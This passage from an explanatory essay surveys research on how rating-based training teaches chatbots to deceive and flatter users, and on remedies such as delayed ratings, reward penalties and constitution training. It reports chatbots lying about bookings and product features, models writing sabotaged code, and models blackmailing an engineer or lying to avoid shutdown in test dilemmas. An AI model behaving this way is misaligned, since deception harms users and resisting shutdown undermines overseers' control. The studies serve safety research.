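Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs from the internal activity of the model writing them. Their method could almost perfectly detect when another model was writing sabotaged code it had been trained to write, but it did little better than chance at recognising their own programming model's incorrect programs. That model may not have represented its errors as deception, or it may have done so in a way the method couldn't detect.

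A more direct test would be to tell the trained booking model that the user can also see the error message, so the lie could not work. A model that lies in order to be believed should then stop, while one that has only learned to follow an error with good news would probably keep lying.

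## Changing the judges or the signal

In the booking experiment, the chatbot's lie worked because the customer couldn't see the error message. Showing the customer that message would have removed the opportunity to deceive without changing the training method. Most faults caused by training on ratings are harder to fix. Proposed remedies range from giving raters better tools to replacing their judgments with written principles.

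### Better-equipped raters

When the Loebner Prize let its judges ask anything they liked in 1995, the programs did much worse. Free questioning may help judges less against language models. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a detective game at an Italian science festival. Players questioned two chatbots about an invented crime, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and had instructions to avoid being shut down. Players knew that one had to tell the truth and the other was free to lie. They could ask each up to four questions before choosing which to shut down.

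Players picked the liar in 235 of 415 games (56.6 per cent), only slightly better than guessing. Those who used all eight questions did no better (56.4 per cent). Players decided when to stop, and the puzzled ones may have carried on longest, so this isn't a fair test of whether extra questions help. But the result agrees with Jones and Bergen's experiment, in which ten more minutes of conversation helped judges a little at most.

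The players' favourite tactics didn't help much either. Many put nearly the same questions to both chatbots, with no clear benefit. Those who accused a chatbot outright were right in 50.6 per cent of games, compared with 60.2 per cent for the rest. The gap could be due to chance, but Candussio and colleagues suggest that the accusers had already made up their minds and were giving the liar a chance to deny it convincingly.

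The liar's style gave it away more than its story did. It answered with a question three times as often as the honest chatbot, much as ELIZA did, and 30 per cent of its replies contained a hedge such as "perhaps", compared with 17 per cent of the honest chatbot's. A simple statistical model based on these habits, reply length and ellipses identified the liar in 75.6 per cent of games.

Software like this could help raters, but it was trained on games in which the researchers already knew who was lying, and developers seldom know which of a model's real answers are lies. Honest models also hedge when they are unsure, so raters who learned to distrust "perhaps" would mark down admissions of uncertainty even more than they do now. If the detector's output became part of the reward, training could teach a model to lie without hedging.

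Using AI to help judges check facts looks more promising. Candussio and colleagues compare their game, *RogueAI*, with debate, a proposed method in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Debate relies on the assumption that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. In the game, neither chatbot saw the other's answers, so the honest one could not point out the other's lies.

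The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues could run the code, but they still accepted 48 per cent of the trained model's wrong programs. Ordinary users who press thumbs-up usually have less expertise and spend less time checking. Better checking also does little when a user approves an answer because they enjoy hearing that they were right.

### Ratings after the outcome is known

A rating at the end of a conversation reflects how well the user expects things to turn out, and a chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested asking for the rating later. In its simulated shop, a customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution but can't see which of three televisions has it. The customer asks a chatbot, decides whether to buy, and rates the service.

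The researchers scored each decision separately from the rating:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying an item that lacked the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable item scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

A language model played the customer during training. When it rated the chatbot immediately, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero, meaning customers would have been better off on average leaving without buying. In one example, the trained chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before rating the chatbot, satisfaction and the true score both rose.

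Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning what they had bought.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
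| Rate of regret (wanting to return the item) | 64% | 23% |

Most companies would see only the first row. Based on that row, the two chatbots were equally good, so nobody would have had a reason to prefer the honest one.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it is hard to justify letting people suffer bad ones to collect training data. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome with a language model. They argue that an inaccurate simulation can still be useful, as long as it doesn't depend on the chatbot's own claims. The chatbot then gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is, because the claim doesn't affect the simulated outcome.

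By that argument, the incentive to exaggerate goes away, but a bad simulation can still reward bad advice. In the shop, the outcome came from a table of product features. Simulating what happens after someone leaves a job or confronts a sister is far harder. Training on later ratings also did little to reduce flattery. On a published sycophancy test where lower is better, the model scored 68.5 per cent before training, 70.0 after training on immediate ratings and 66.7 after training on later ratings.

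Evidence from real use is thin so far. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate a chatbot conversation right away and again when they received an email on a similar subject. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of these conversations, falling in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT had said, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another thought more highly of an answer after reading papers on the subject.

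The overall fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers tested five qualities and only trust changed significantly, so the result may be due to chance. More than two thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework, so the study also provides little evidence about personal advice.

Delaying the rating helps only if the user has found out by then whether the answer was good. Claude users who had come to believe something false continued to approve of the conversation, and they might have given the same thumbs-up a week later. Someone who took bad advice about a marriage may never learn how the alternative would have gone.

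### Independent raters

Another option is to have someone other than the person who asked the question judge the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs. If they are right, this should help, because a stranger is less likely to share the asker's mistaken beliefs.

Suppose 30 per cent of people hold a certain misconception. They prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 80 per cent of the time, and everyone else prefers the agreeing answer 35 per cent of the time. If the people who state the misconception also rate the answers, the agreeing answer wins 80 per cent of comparisons. If randomly chosen strangers rate the same answers, it wins 48.5 per cent, so agreement is no longer rewarded.

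Nobody has tested the conjecture, though researchers could do so simply by showing the same pairs of answers to the people who asked and to strangers, then comparing their choices. The result would matter for Chatbot Arena too, since its voters judge answers to their own requests.

Shapira and colleagues suggest the bias may also arise because raters choose the more supportive answer out of kindness, without sharing the belief it supports. If so, strangers would have much the same bias. Strangers also can't correct a misconception that nearly everyone holds, and they know less than the user about whether an answer was useful.

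### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

If raters can't be made impartial, developers can correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer agrees with a false claim by the user, and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty, λ (lambda), depends on the optimization pressure β:

λ = (1 ÷ β) × ln(average of exp(β × reward) for agreeing answers ÷ the same average for other answers)

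Both averages are over the base model's answers, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the formula gives a negative number, training would reduce agreement even without a penalty, so the penalty is zero.

In the earlier worked example, every agreeing answer had a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. The formula gives λ = 0.5, which cancels the gap exactly, so agreement stays at 30 per cent however strong the pressure. Without this adjustment, it would have reached 76 per cent at β = 4.

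Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest sufficient correction. Among policies that agree with false claims no more often than the base model does, it gives the one closest to what training would have produced without the penalty. Closeness here means low KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

For any one request, the penalty reduces the chance of every agreeing answer by the same factor. A clear correction therefore keeps its advantage over a muddled one, and the agreeing answers stay in the same proportions to each other. Changing those proportions would move the policy further from the original without reducing agreement any more. A smaller penalty would let agreement rise above its starting level, and a larger one would change the policy more than the limit requires.

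The limit only stops training from making a model more sycophantic. A model that agreed with 30 per cent of false claims before training still agrees with 30 per cent afterwards, so a developer who wants less sycophancy needs a larger penalty. Calculating a separate λ for every request would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all of them. This keeps agreement with false claims steady on average, but it can still rise on some requests.

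Computing A is the hardest part. A detector has to recognise that the user's claim is false and that the answer endorses it. But people often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a model can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. If the detector mistakes a true claim for a false one, the penalty trains the model to contradict people who are right.

Strong training also magnifies the effect of the detector's misses. Suppose it misses one in five of the base model's agreeing answers, perhaps those that accept the false claim without repeating it. With λ = 0.5, agreement still rises from 30 to 49 per cent at β = 4 and to 93 per cent at β = 10. By then, almost all the agreeing answers are ones the detector misses.

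Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. We don't yet know whether the smallest correction preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty would.

### Written principles and AI judges

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or other models, which needn't inherit the raters' bias. But a language model used as a rater can have the same weakness. A language model played the customer in Liang and colleagues' shop, and its immediate ratings rose as the chatbot's advice got worse. It had only the information a human customer would have had, so the same false claims misled it. The commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic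 answers more often than people did, which suggests that AI judges can add biases of their own.

Developers can also use principles as training material. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. They tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests before the extra training.

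| Extra training material | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| Examples of good behaviour in dilemmas much like the tests | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | about 3% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice conversations worked best, even though they resembled the tests least and were a tenth of the size of the other two sets. The model trained on them also had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, so that step produced most of the benefit.

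Training on examples close to the test has the same drawback as HeX's prepared jokes about sums. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

In a test that bears directly on ratings, Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing examples for the first row of the table using scores from the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training. This worked even worse than having a language model check whether the AI had behaved well. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of proper behaviour in such situations.

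Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. With a large enough set, blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and in further experiments the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same on realistic tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The two studies used different models and documents, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

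Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a more cautious overall judgment. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments, which found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. So a good result on blackmail dilemmas is weak evidence about whether Claude will flatter someone in a chat about their marriage.

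*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more direct evidence on sycophancy. AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten known faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods significantly reduced each fault, and the improvement carried over to larger models and to a test the agents hadn't used. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents needed public tests to improve against, and Williams and colleagues' manipulative models had often passed the standard sycophancy tests.

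None of this makes the later rewards safe. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. If a company teaches a model honest principles and then trains it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, those ratings may still reward flattery.

Judges that read only what a model writes may also see less of its reasoning in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity, which could reveal problems that don't show in its answers or written reasoning.

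### Refusing to release a model

A company can also decline to release a model that people like. After the GPT-4o episode, in which OpenAI had given favourable user ratings more weight than testers' doubts, the company promised in May 2025 to treat problems with behaviour, namely hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. Until then it had used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. OpenAI also said it would act on testers' impressions even when the measurements looked good, and would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

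The promise about testers' impressions is probably harder to keep. A failed test gives a company a clear reason to delay, but the company has to weigh a few testers' unease against good scores and pleased users.

Blocking a release protects the public from one version of a faulty model but doesn't remove the cause of the fault. If the company trains the next version on the same signals, the fault may return. If it keeps revising a model until one version passes, it selects for good results on those tests, which newer models often recognise as tests.
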